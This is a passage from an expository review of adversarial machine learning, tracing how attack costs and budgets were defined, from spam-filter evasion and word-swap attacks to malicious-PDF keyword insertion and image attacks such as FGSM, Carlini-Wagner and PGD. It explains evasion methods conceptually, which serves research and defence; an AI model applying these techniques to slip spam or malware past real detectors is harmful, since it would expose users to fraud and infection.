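| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |

Under the uniform cost function, the dictionary attack on naive Bayes has a cost about a third lower than the attack with common words, but it takes ten times as many queries. Neither the cost function nor the word count used in the good word experiments includes queries.

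### Why L1 was the efficient case

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended this work to more kinds of filter and more cost functions. They measured the cost of an input x by its weighted Lp distance from the ideal attack y:

cost = (c₁|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + c₂|x₂ − y₂|ᵖ + … + c_D|x_D − y_D|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Here D is the number of features, and each c sets how heavily a change to one feature counts relative to the others. Setting p to 1 gives Lowd and Meek's linear cost function, and setting it to 2 gives a weighted straight-line distance.

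The filters they studied divide the feature space into a flagged region and an accepted region, at least one of which is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions of a linear filter are convex. If a detector accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour, its accepted region is a sphere, which is also convex.

A cost with p = 1 helps the attacker when the flagged region is convex, because only a few disguises need testing. With two equally priced features, the disguises that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal spam, and each of its four corners changes only one feature. If the filter flags all four corners, convexity means it also flags everything between them, so no disguise within the budget gets through. If one corner gets through, the attacker has a disguise that costs C. With D features there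 are 2D corners, so 2D queries are enough to tell whether a budget of C suffices. The attacker then raises or lowers C and repeats the test until the lowest sufficient budget is known precisely enough.

With p = 2, the disguises that cost at most C form a ball, which has no corners. If the filter flags a set of points on the ball's surface, the attacker can rule out only the flat-sided shape whose corners are those points. In two dimensions, a shape with a dozen corners nearly fills the circle, but the number of corners needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

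Suppose there are 100 features, the attacker wants a disguise within 50% of the minimum cost, and the initial upper and lower bounds on that minimum differ by a factor of 1,000. Under L1, the search takes at most five rounds of 200 queries, or 1,000 in total. Under L2, the lower bound that Nelson and colleagues proved is 1.8 to the power of 49, or about 3 trillion queries in the worst case.

But changing p doesn't make a filter harder to evade. The 3 trillion queries are needed to guarantee a nearly minimal L2 cost, which a spammer may not care about. With 100 features, the spammer could run the L1 search instead and accept an answer whose L2 cost is at most roughly ten times the minimum. The bound is informative about security only if L2 describes what the attacker cares about and an attack at ten times the minimum cost would be worthless.

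When the accepted region is the convex one, Nelson and colleagues found a randomised method that works for every Lp cost with p of at least 1. For D features it needs on the order of D⁵ queries, which is 10 billion for 100 features before constants and logarithmic factors. Computer scientists call this efficient because the number of queries grows polynomially with D, not exponentially, but no spammer could send 10 billion test messages unnoticed. L1 was the only one of these costs for which they had efficient methods at every level of precision, whether the accepted or the rejected region was convex.

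### Is L1 an edit distance for email?

Besides efficiency, Nelson and colleagues argued that weighted L1 costs suit many attacks because the cost rises with the size of each change, and because attackers care about some features more than others. Both points hold for every p in their formula, but only L1 adds up the costs of the individual changes, which is reasonable if each change is a separate piece of work. They also called the L1 norm "a natural measure of edit distance for email spam", with larger weights for parts that are costly to remove, such as the link to the spammer's website.

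Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Turning "viagra" into "vi@gra" takes one substitution, so the edit distance is 1. A filter that records which words are present gives a different count. The feature for "viagra" goes from 1 to 0 and the feature for "vi@gra" goes from 0 to 1, so the L1 distance is 2. Other changes to an email show larger differences:

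| Change to the email | Character edits | L1 distance in the word list |
|---|---|---|
| "viagra" becomes "vi@gra" | 1 | 2 |
| "money" becomes "cash" | 5 | 2 |
| Adding "grammaticality" and a space | 15 | 1 |
| Moving the last sentence to the top | dozens | 0 |

Disguising "viagra" is the smallest change measured in character edits, but it ties for the largest in L1 distance. Moving the sentence is the largest change in character edits and the smallest in L1 distance.

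L1 distance matches edit distance more closely if an edit means inserting, deleting or replacing a whole word. Adding 20 new words is then 20 edits and an L1 distance of 20, so the two measures agree exactly for good word attacks. But replacing a word is one edit and two changes in the word list. Disguising one word, which spammers already did often in 2004, therefore adds as much L1 distance as adding two new words.

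Edit distance may also not be what the attacker wants to minimise. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Classifier Evasion*, suggest it as a possible cost for a spammer, but also describe the cost as the change in the message's value. These two measures can differ greatly. Changing one character of the web address can make the advertisement worthless, while adding hundreds of good words in invisible text leaves its value intact. They also point out that several emails can have the same list of words. A distance between word lists can't distinguish such emails, even if one reads well and another is gibberish.

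Prices of zero also cause mathematical problems. Nelson and colleagues could give an infinite price to a feature that the attacker must never change and leave it out of the search. But their guarantee did not hold if a feature had a price of zero, because the attacker could change that feature by any amount and the search would have no limit. Lowd and Meek likewise required every price to be above zero. For a spammer who hides good words from the reader, the true price of adding each word is close to zero.

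### Swapping one word for another

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik objected to using distance at all. Research since Lowd and Meek, they observed, had used the same L1 distance or variations on it. By that measure, a spammer who writes "cash" for "money", or "claerance" for "clearance", is counted as making two changes, even though the message still serves its purpose. Li and Vorobeychik note that the same problem arises outside email. Two different Unix commands can copy the same file, so an attacker can rewrite a malicious script without altering what it does.

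They proposed a cost function that groups interchangeable features into equivalence classes. For each feature, the function uses the lowest-cost match among the changed members of its class. If a class contains only "money" and "cash", each with a cost of 1, deleting "money" costs 1, but also adding "cash" brings the total to 0 because the added word fully offsets the deleted one.

Ten such swaps therefore cost 20 under the uniform L1 cost, 0 under the equivalence-based cost, and 10 under the synonym costs that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004. The last figure is 10 because their features were positions in the text, so replacing the word in one position counts as a single change. A budget of 15 would rule out the attack under L1 and allow it under the other two, though the spammer does the same work and sends the same email in every case.

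Li and Vorobeychik simulated attacks on a public collection of Enron email, grouping words that differ by a few letters into classes. The attacks had a much lower cost under the equivalence-based function than under L1, and the difference grew with the size of the classes. Part of this result is true by definition, since an attack that uses swaps must have a lower cost once swaps count as zero. The experiment shows how much L1 overstates the cost of an attack if swaps take a spammer no effort, but it doesn't measure how much effort they take in practice. Karlberger and colleagues' tests on real filters are better evidence that such swaps are useful.

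In the published NeurIPS conference reviews of the paper, one reviewer noticed that, for the same budget, the classifiers did not do much worse under the new cost function than under L1. Li and Vorobeychik replied that with one- and two-letter variants the difference is usually largest at a budget of 5. A much smaller budget is too little for an effective attack under either function, and a large one is enough under both, so a test with a large budget can hide a badly chosen cost function.

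Swaps also affect how a filter should choose its features. Designers often drop less informative words to reduce overfitting. But if the filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash", which the filter ignores. Li and Vorobeychik concluded that filters under attack should usually keep more features. Another reviewer saw no shift toward more features in most of their plots. Li and Vorobeychik answered that the shift appears if one picks the smallest number of features that gives the lowest error, and said they did not claim that it always occurs.

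One of their defences replaces each class with a single feature, such as "contains money or cash", so that a swap within the class doesn't change the filter's input. On the Enron emails this often beat two earlier defences based on game theory, but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. A more elaborate defence, which chooses the filter's weights by predicting how each spammer will respond, did much better than the earlier methods on all three collections tested.

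An attacker can't make unlimited free swaps, because an email full of misspellings and odd synonyms will eventually put off even gullible readers. The second reviewer asked whether anyone could locate that point, since a filter needn't catch disguises that no spammer would use. Li and Vorobeychik said that they had capped the attacker's cost for this reason, but that where to set the cap was an open question. Answering it would require data on how response rates vary with an email's content. Their main comparisons used a cap of 5 with 5 queries and a cap of 20 with 10 queries.

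*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), a longer version of the work, described the cap as the largest departure from the ideal attack that the attacker will tolerate. It added a second model without a cap, in which the attacker weighs the cost of each change against how innocent the result looks to the filter. Li and Vorobeychik also reported that their defences held up when the assumed model of the attacker was wrong, which Dalvi and colleagues had not tested. Exact costs therefore matter less to the defender, but the finding doesn't show what the changes actually cost spammers.

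## Fixed worst-case limits on the attacker, 2006 to 2014

Dalvi and colleagues calculated their spammer's budget from prices and a gain, both of which a defender can only guess. From 2006, other researchers replaced these with a single number, the largest change an attacker may make to an input, and designed classifiers to handle the worst change within that limit.

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let an adversary delete up to K features from each input by setting them to zero, as when a word disappears from an email or a camera pixel goes dead. Their examples include failing sensors and dying neurons as well as spammers. They didn't want to guess how likely each deletion was, so they assumed the most harmful one.

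### The K largest contributions

The worst deletions are easy to find for a linear classifier. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A feature with value x and weight w contributes y × w × x towards the correct answer, and the adversary deletes the K features that contribute most. If four features contribute 3, 2, 1 and −1, their total is 5. With K = 2, the adversary deletes the first two and the total falls to 0. Every deletion counts equally towards the limit of K, so the adversary does not have to solve a knapsack problem.

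Globerson and Roweis built this adversary into the training of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard kind of classifier. An ordinary linear SVM penalises each training example whose total is below 1, by the amount of the shortfall. The robust version calculates the shortfall after the worst deletions:

penalty = max(0, 1 − total + sum of the K largest contributions).

Training minimises the sum of these penalties plus a term that discourages large weights. The difficulty is that the K largest contributions change whenever the weights change. Globerson and Roweis therefore rewrote their sum as the smallest possible value of

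K × z + the amounts by which individual contributions exceed z,

where z can be any number. In the example, z = 2 gives 4 + 1 = 5, which is the sum of the two largest contributions, while z = 0 and z = 3 both give 6. The training program can now choose the weights and the z values together in a single minimisation. The result is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. It was practical for about a thousand examples with a thousand features each.

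This model lets the adversary delete different features from each input, whereas a broken camera pixel is missing from every picture. Globerson and Roweis also considered deleting the same features from all inputs, which they recognised as less pessimistic. They found an efficient way to solve that version only when there were few enough possible sets of features to try them all. For 10 pixels out of 784, there are more than 10²² sets. They therefore ran their experiments on the version that allows different deletions for each input.

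The limit also covers only deletions, but spammers add words too. Adding a good word changes a feature from 0 to 1, which no deletion can do, so a spammer who adds 400 good words and removes nothing uses none of the budget.

### Deletions that change the digit

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits that are hard for an ordinary SVM to tell apart, such as 4 and 9. They trained on 50 images of each digit, then deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image, in steps of 25. The robust classifier's error rate rose more slowly than the ordinary SVM's.

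But the test deletions were random, and most pixels in these images are black background, where deletion has no effect. Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each pair of digits and deletion level, using the value that worked best on other images damaged in the same way. With 50 pixels deleted, the error in telling 4 from 7 fell as K rose to about 25. K was therefore a training setting that helped against random damage. The tests don't show how well the classifier withstands an adversary who deletes the K most useful pixels.

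Globerson and Roweis showed what such an adversary would delete at K = 50. The deletions made a five look like a three, an eight look very much like a five, and a nine look very much like a seven. They took this as a sign that their method could identify informative features, but it is a problem for an attack budget. If a person would also read the altered eight as a five, a classifier that labels it a five hasn't made a mistake, yet the training method penalises it. Fifty pixels are only 6% of the image, but the adversary deletes all of them from the pen strokes, which cover a small part of the image.

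The spam tests had a similar problem. One collection described each email by 57 terms, and the tests deleted up to 50 of them. In another collection, with 185 terms, deleting more than about 20 left both classifiers no better than always guessing the more common class.

### A cap on total importance

A limit on the number of deleted pixels treats a corner pixel and a central one alike. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) instead gave each feature an importance value and capped the total value of the deleted features at N. If three features have values of 1, 1 and 5, an adversary with N = 4 can delete the first two but not the third. The first version of the paper (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) suggested that a value could also represent the cost of obtaining a feature, such as the price of a medical test.

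These values resemble Dalvi and colleagues' prices, but in the main experiments Dekel and colleagues derived them from the defender's data, basing each one on how much the feature alone reveals about the correct class. They explained that with equal values, even a small N let the adversary "completely devastate" every classifier they tried on one collection of digits. They argued that a designer could protect important pixels with more reliable sensors. That is reasonable for hardware faults, but someone editing an image file can delete a central pixel as easily as a corner one. The unequal values made it possible to compare the classifiers, but they restricted the adversary most where an attack would do the most damage.

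An experiment by Dekel and colleagues shows how the cap affects training. They generated examples with 20 ordinary features, gave a fifth of the examples the wrong label, and added two features that each copied the label. They set the value of each copy at 10 and N at 20, so the adversary could delete both. The ordinary SVM put almost all its weight on the copies, and without them it got 47.7% of the test examples wrong, which is close to guessing. The robust classifier got 22% wrong, slightly more than the 20% error that the wrong labels made unavoidable.

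Unequal values also made the calculation harder. The exact training problem can grow exponentially with the number of features, so Dekel and colleagues solved a smaller problem that is equivalent only if every value is 0 or 1. Otherwise it is an approximation with a proven limit on the error. Their simulated adversary first deleted the features that did the most damage per unit of value. As in the knapsack problem, this shortcut can miss the most damaging combination, so the results may overstate how robust the classifiers were.

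### The worst change to a linear score

Limits based on norms avoid these difficulties when the classifier is linear and its features can take any value. Write the score of an input x as w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the features, and b is a constant. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, the score changes by w·δ, whatever the original input was. The largest change that a perturbation of norm at most epsilon can cause is

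max w·δ = ε × ‖w‖\*.

Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, defined as the largest change that a perturbation of norm 1 can cause. The formula follows because multiplying a perturbation by epsilon multiplies both its norm and its effect on the score by epsilon. The dual norm itself depends on which norm limits the attacker:

- **L1.** As with Lowd and Meek's linear costs, the best attack changes only one feature, here the one with the largest weight. The dual norm is the size of that weight.
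- **L-infinity.** The attacker can change every feature by up to epsilon, and changing one leaves no less for the others. The strongest attack therefore changes all of them by the full amount, each in the harmful direction. The dual norm is the sum of the sizes of the weights.
- **L2.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most the L2 norm of w times the L2 norm of δ. It reaches this maximum when the changes are proportional to the weights, so the dual of L2 is L2 itself.

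Suppose a filter has three features with weights 6, 3 and −2, and a spammer with an epsilon of 1 wants to lower the score as far as possible.

| Norm | Changes to the three features | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | −1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| L2 | −0.86, −0.43, +0.29 | 7 |
| L-infinity | −1, −1, +1 | 11 |

The formula also gives the minimal adversarial cost with one division. If an email scores 3.5 above the threshold, the smallest perturbation that reaches the threshold is 3.5/6, or about 0.58, under L1, 0.5 under L2, and about 0.32 under L-infinity. Repeating this for every email in a test set gives the robust accuracy at every epsilon without simulating any attacks. If each feature had its own cost and could only be present or absent, finding the minimum for each email would require solving a knapsack problem.

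If feature values are bounded, the formula can overstate the damage. When pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L1 budget of 20 can't use it all on one pixel. The attacker has to move on to the pixel with the next largest weight, and so on, much as Globerson and Roweis's adversary does.

The derivation also shows that a designer who expects L1 attacks should keep the largest weight small, whereas one who expects L-infinity attacks should keep the sum of the weights small. Dekel and colleagues capped the largest weight so that the classifier relied on many features. They warned that the common practice of concentrating weight on a few features makes a classifier easier to attack. But the derivation works equally well for every norm, so it gives no reason to think that a real attacker faces any particular one.

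### Ordinary training as a defence

Researchers already used norms of the weights in training, but for regularisation, which penalises large weights so that a classifier doesn't fit accidents of its training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that training with this penalty is equivalent to training against an adversary who can disturb the training examples within a budget.

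In their model, the adversary has a total budget of c to divide among all the examples. Training against the worst disturbance is then the same as minimising

c × ‖w‖\* + the sum of the ordinary SVM penalties on the undisturbed examples.

The result requires training data that no linear classifier can classify perfectly. Any choice of weights then leaves at least one example on the wrong side of the threshold, and that example's penalty rises in direct proportion to any further harmful change in its score. The adversary can use the whole budget on that example and add c × ‖w‖\* to the total penalty. Splitting the budget among several examples can't add more, because each unit of disturbance adds at most ‖w‖\* to any penalty.

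An SVM with the usual L2 penalty is therefore already trained for the worst case under an L2 budget. The standard version penalises the square of the norm, which is equivalent with a different constant. Designers who adjusted the strength of the penalty to improve accuracy were also setting an attack budget.

The budget is small, however, since all the training examples share it. With c = 10 and 10,000 emails, the average disturbance is 0.001 per email. If the adversary could disturb every email by up to 10, the total could reach 100,000. Xu and colleagues considered separate limits for each example too pessimistic, because they allow the worst case to happen to every example at once. That objection is fair if the disturbance is noise, but spammers don't share a budget, and each can disguise every email they send, so a separate limit for each email describes them better.

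Xu and colleagues recommended choosing the norm to suit the disturbance. Using ordinary L2 regularisation amounts to assuming that disturbances are equally large in every direction, and Xu and colleagues expected a different penalty to work better where this is false. One suggestion was to split the training data in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and choose a norm that fits the differences. For a spam filter, this would measure how emails normally vary, which may have little to do with which changes a spammer can easily make.

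Xu and colleagues extended the equivalence to SVMs that transform the inputs before drawing a boundary, with the budget measured after the transformation. An attacker changes the original input, so the result is useful for security only if disturbances before and after the transformation are related. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, published a counterexample to a theorem in which Xu and colleagues directly related the two.

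### A maximum distance for curved boundaries

The dual-norm formula doesn't apply to neural networks or to SVMs with curved boundaries, where the effect of a change depends on the input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, developed an attack for any classifier whose score varies smoothly. They considered realistic constraints on attackers too complex for existing game-theoretic models, and gave their attacker a maximum distance instead of prices and a gain. Writing g(x) for the score, with higher values meaning more suspicious, the attacker's problem is to

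minimise g(x) over all x with d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where x⁰ is the original input and d is a measure of distance.

The attack uses gradient descent. The attacker computes how the score changes with each feature, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step goes beyond d_max, the algorithm projects the input back onto the edge of the permitted region. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling, which can happen before it finds the lowest-scoring input in that region.

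Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They started with an image of a 3 and limited the total change, measured by L1 distance, to 5,000 grey levels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). This limit allows about 20 pixels to change from black to white, or all 784 pixels to change by about 6 levels each. The SVM classified the altered image as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one.

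In a second version, they added a term that rewards resemblance to known examples of the target class. With the same limit of 5,000 grey levels, the result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The budget therefore allows both an image that is still recognisably a 3 and one whose correct label is doubtful. The same problem had already arisen with Globerson and Roweis's deletions.

### Keywords added to malicious PDFs

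The main experiment dealt with malicious code that criminals hide in PDF files. Some detectors look for this code by counting the keywords that describe a file's parts. Removing a part can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy because the format lets anyone update a document by attaching new objects at the end, as *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) explains. Biggio and colleagues therefore allowed their attacker only to add keywords, and d_max was the number added.

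The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with about 100 different keywords. Each detector was set to flag 0.5% of the harmless files, and the attacker's limit, d_max, ranged from 0 to 50. Adding between 5 and 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past the linear SVM. Most of the time the attack added the same keyword repeatedly, as expected from the L1 derivation. Evading SVMs with curved boundaries took more additions.

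Neural networks at first seemed much more robust still, largely because the attack was weak against them. Their scores hardly changed across large regions, so the gradient-based search had no useful direction to follow and stopped early. When Biggio and colleagues added a reward for resembling harmless files, the attack succeeded much more often at the same d_max. With the same reward, the attack on the linear SVM needed more additions. A curve of evasion rates against d_max therefore depends on the attack algorithm as well as the detector.

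These results assume an attacker who knows the detector completely. Biggio and colleagues also simulated one who submits 100 files to the real detector and trains a substitute on the labels it returns. Without the resemblance term, this attacker did only slightly worse than the one with complete knowledge. The 100 queries are not part of d_max.

Biggio and colleagues wrote that a distance "should reflect the adversary's effort" or the cost of the changes. The rule against removing keywords does this by excluding a change that is difficult in practice. The count of added keywords does it less well, because every addition counts as 1. They explain that an attacker can add one common keyword by inserting comments, but that others require embedded code or extra pages. They also assumed that turning the altered counts back into a file would be easy, and did not build the files to check that they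 still worked.

They used L1 distance in both experiments, measuring changes to grey levels in the digit experiment and to keywords in the other. The digit experiment, which they called a toy example, has no attacker whose effort the distance could reflect. They also mentioned a spammer who can change only a certain number of words without losing the message's meaning. That limit reflects the value of the message rather than the spammer's effort.

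### Choosing the strength of a test

A broader framework for testing classifiers deals with the question of how strong the simulated attacker should be. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, describe an attacker's capability in four parts:

- whether the attacker can influence the training data or only the inputs to the finished classifier;
- whether, and how far, the attack changes the proportions of malicious and legitimate examples;
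- how many examples of each class the attacker controls, and which ones;
- which features the attacker can change and by how much, given practical constraints such as keeping a malicious program working.

They recommend repeating the test at increasing attack strengths rather than at one fixed strength. In their spam experiment, an attacker who knew every weight could add or disguise up to n_max words per email. They compared eight filters trained on 10,000 emails, combining two training methods with four vocabulary sizes. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well. As n_max rose, their performance fell at very different rates, and each filter let all the spam through once n_max reached a value between 30 and 50. A logistic regression filter with a 20,000-word vocabulary did best at every level of attack, so a designer could choose it without knowing how many words a real spammer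 would change.

The method doesn't identify a single best classifier if one is better against weak attacks and another against strong ones. This happened when Biggio and colleagues tested detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like. They raised the poisoned share of the training data from 0 to 50%, since they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to control more than half. One detector was slightly better on clean data but fell behind when only about 1% of the data was poisoned. The other was almost unaffected up to 30%. They recommended the second, unless the designer considers it unrealistic for an attacker to poison more than 1%. With 20,000 normal packets in the training set, 1% is about 200 malicious packets. The designer has to judge from knowledge of the network whether an attacker could insert that many, because the curve doesn't show it.

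A third experiment, on a system that checks both a fingerprint and a face, limited the impostor to faking one of them. The system's threshold let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors. About 10% got in with a perfect copy of the right person's face, and about 70% with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Either attack changes one feature out of two, so they count as equally strong under the budget, however hard each copy is to make. Biggio and colleagues assumed perfect copies because making and testing real ones is cumbersome, and they acknowledged that this assumption could be too pessimistic.

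They also acknowledged that their framework gives only high-level guidelines, and that a detailed simulation needs knowledge of the particular application. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) describe the effort a good defence should demand of attackers in terms of time, skills and resources. Their example is the image spam that spread in 2006 and 2007. They suggest it may have declined partly because images took longer to generate and more bandwidth to send than text, which limited how many messages a spammer could send. To imitate legitimate images, spammers would have needed more colours and elements, and so even larger files. A count of changed features would not include the extra time or bandwidth.

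## Norm limits on image pixels, 2013 to 2026

A limit on the distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images, which Biggio and colleagues had used in what they called a toy example with digits, soon became the usual budget in tests of image classifiers. The shift began with deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes people could hardly see could make such networks mislabel photographs. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

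### The smallest change that fools a network

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the cheapest change that works, using L2 distance as the cost:

minimise ‖r‖₂ so that the network gives x + r a chosen wrong label and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

Here r is the perturbation. The exact minimum is hard to find for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising the size of r times a constant, plus the network's loss, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the chosen label. They then varied the constant to find a small perturbation that still succeeded.

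Szegedy and colleagues looked at small distances because a tiny change doesn't normally turn one object into another, so a good classifier should give both images the same label. This reasoning doesn't favour L2 over other norms, and it doesn't involve an attacker. They were studying blind spots in what networks learn and did not present the distance as a measure of anyone's effort.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported the root-mean-square change in pixel values, which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values. For the photo classifier AlexNet, the change averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and white. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average was between 0.058 and 0.14, depending on the classifier. Perturbations averaging 0.058 fooled one of these classifiers on every digit, while random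 noise of size 0.1 fooled it on none.

### One equal step for every pixel

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for choosing L-infinity. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 brightness levels and discards anything finer. They argued that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer if no value changes by more than one level. The argument applies to each value separately, as an L-infinity limit does. But it addresses which changes a classifier should ignore rather than which changes an attacker can make. An attacker who saves the image in the usual 8-bit format loses any change much smaller than one level.

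They also explained why such small changes have such a large effect. Under an L-infinity limit, the largest change in a linear classifier's score is epsilon times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it grows with the number of inputs. A 299-by-299-pixel colour photograph has 268,203 values, about 342 times as many as an MNIST digit, so the same epsilon can move the score about 342 times as far if the average weight size is the same.

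Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were close enough for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method first calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss for the correct label would change with each pixel value. It then keeps only the sign of each entry and changes every value by epsilon in that direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss).

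If three values have gradients of 0.4, −0.01 and 2, and epsilon is 8 levels, the attack changes them by +8, −8 and +8. The third gradient is 200 times the size of the second, but both values change by the full 8 levels. Finally, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the attacker clips any value outside the valid range, such as a brightness above 255. The attack needs only one gradient calculation.

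Goodfellow and colleagues used a different epsilon for each image dataset. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, it was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixel values. On MNIST it was 0.25, or about 64 levels, far more than the precision of the file. They argued that each MNIST pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate a range of values 0.5 wide, and that people could still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, they used 0.1 after rescaling the pixel values and gave no separate reason. The attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST digits and another misclassify 87.15% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

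In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014), training a network on a mixture of original and attacked digits cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Both training and testing used a one-step attack, so the result doesn't show how the network would do against a more thorough search within the same epsilon, the limit on how much each pixel can change.

Epsilon soon became a setting in shared software. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a trade-off in which larger values fool the classifier more often but are easier for people to notice. The gain could be small. When Kurakin and colleagues tried values from 2 to 32 levels on ImageNet, the error rate stayed between 63% and 69%, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

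### A limit on the number of changed pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, measured attack strength by the number of pixels changed, the L0 measure. Their attack calculates how each pixel of an MNIST digit affects the network's score for every class. It picks the pair of pixels that best raises the target digit's score while lowering the others, sets both to full brightness, and repeats until the network gives the wrong answer or the attack reaches a cap on changed pixels.

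"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" (2016) capped its attack at 14.5% of an image's pixels because the success rate, 97.1% at that cap, hardly rose with a higher one. The attack changed pixels in pairs, so the cap allowed 112 of the 784, though the average successful attack changed only 32. A test with online volunteers also supported the cap, since people began to misread many more digits above 14.29%, which is again 112 pixels. But the volunteers were asked only to read the digits, so the test didn't measure whether they noticed the changes, and bright speckles can be obvious without making a digit unreadable.

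Papernot and colleagues came closer than the two earlier papers to arguing from the attacker's effort. They observed that malicious programs are harder to alter than images, so an attack that needs fewer changes is more useful there. They acknowledged that choosing pixels more carefully takes more computing, although each of their attacks took less than a second. Their list of possible attackers includes one who can submit only a limited number of inputs, but the 14.5% cap doesn't limit computing time or the number of inputs.

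### Three norms because all three were in use

A low success rate can be misleading when the attack is weak, as happened with defensive distillation, which trains one network on the probabilities produced by another. The defence was reported to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

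Carlini and Wagner's longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), presented new attacks that minimise L0, L2 and L-infinity distance. They said that no distance perfectly matches human perception and that they "pass no judgement" on which of the three is best. They used all three because earlier researchers had used them and because the defence's inventors had claimed security under two of them. The table shows the average distance needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. L0 is in pixels, and the other two are calculated from pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

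| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. Distillation nearly doubled the L2 distance on CIFAR-10, but the other L2 distance and both L0 distances rose by only 15% to 25%. The earlier attacks had failed because distillation made the network's outputs so extreme that the computer rounded many gradients to zero.

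The distances also depend on how well the attack searches. Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner minimised the sum of the distance and a second term that falls as the model gets closer to choosing the wrong label. They tried seven formulas for the second term, and the best produced perturbations about three times smaller than the worst.

Of the three norms, L2 was the easiest to minimise, because it changes smoothly with every pixel and so suits gradient descent. The number of changed pixels (L0) doesn't change smoothly, so Carlini and Wagner ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time excluding the pixel that contributed least. L-infinity gives the simplest attack when epsilon is fixed, but finding the smallest epsilon that works is harder. The norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent reduced the change to one pixel while the change to another grew. Carlini and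 Wagner solved this by penalising every change above a threshold and gradually lowering the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner considered running time mainly to check that the attacks were practical, and none took more than a few minutes per image. Their L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but their L0 and L2 attacks found perturbations 2 to 10 times smaller. As with Lowd and Meek's word lists, an attacker who did more work could succeed with a smaller change. On ImageNet, they could produce any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each colour value, a change no one could see.

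### Training against the worst case

The epsilons that became standard appear in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained networks to minimise the average loss after the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over the network's weights: the average, over training images, of the largest loss at x + δ with ‖δ‖ at most epsilon.

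Globerson and Roweis had used the same kind of worst-case training with deleted features. For a neural network, the trainer has to search for the largest loss. Mądry and colleagues did so with projected gradient descent, which works like Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack but takes small gradient sign steps. For their CIFAR-10 network, the search went as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the permitted range. If a colour value was 100 and epsilon is 8, the range is 92 to 108, and the value might start at 103.
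2. Calculate the gradient, and move every value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. The value of 103 might become 105.
3. Move any value that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value. A value that reaches 109 goes back to 108.
4. Recalculate the gradient at the new image and repeat, seven times in all.

Because the gradient changes as the image does, a pixel's value may go up in one round and down in the next. The one-step attack can't make such corrections. They help the attacker but add a lot of computation to training, since each image needs seven extra gradient calculations every time the network trains on it.

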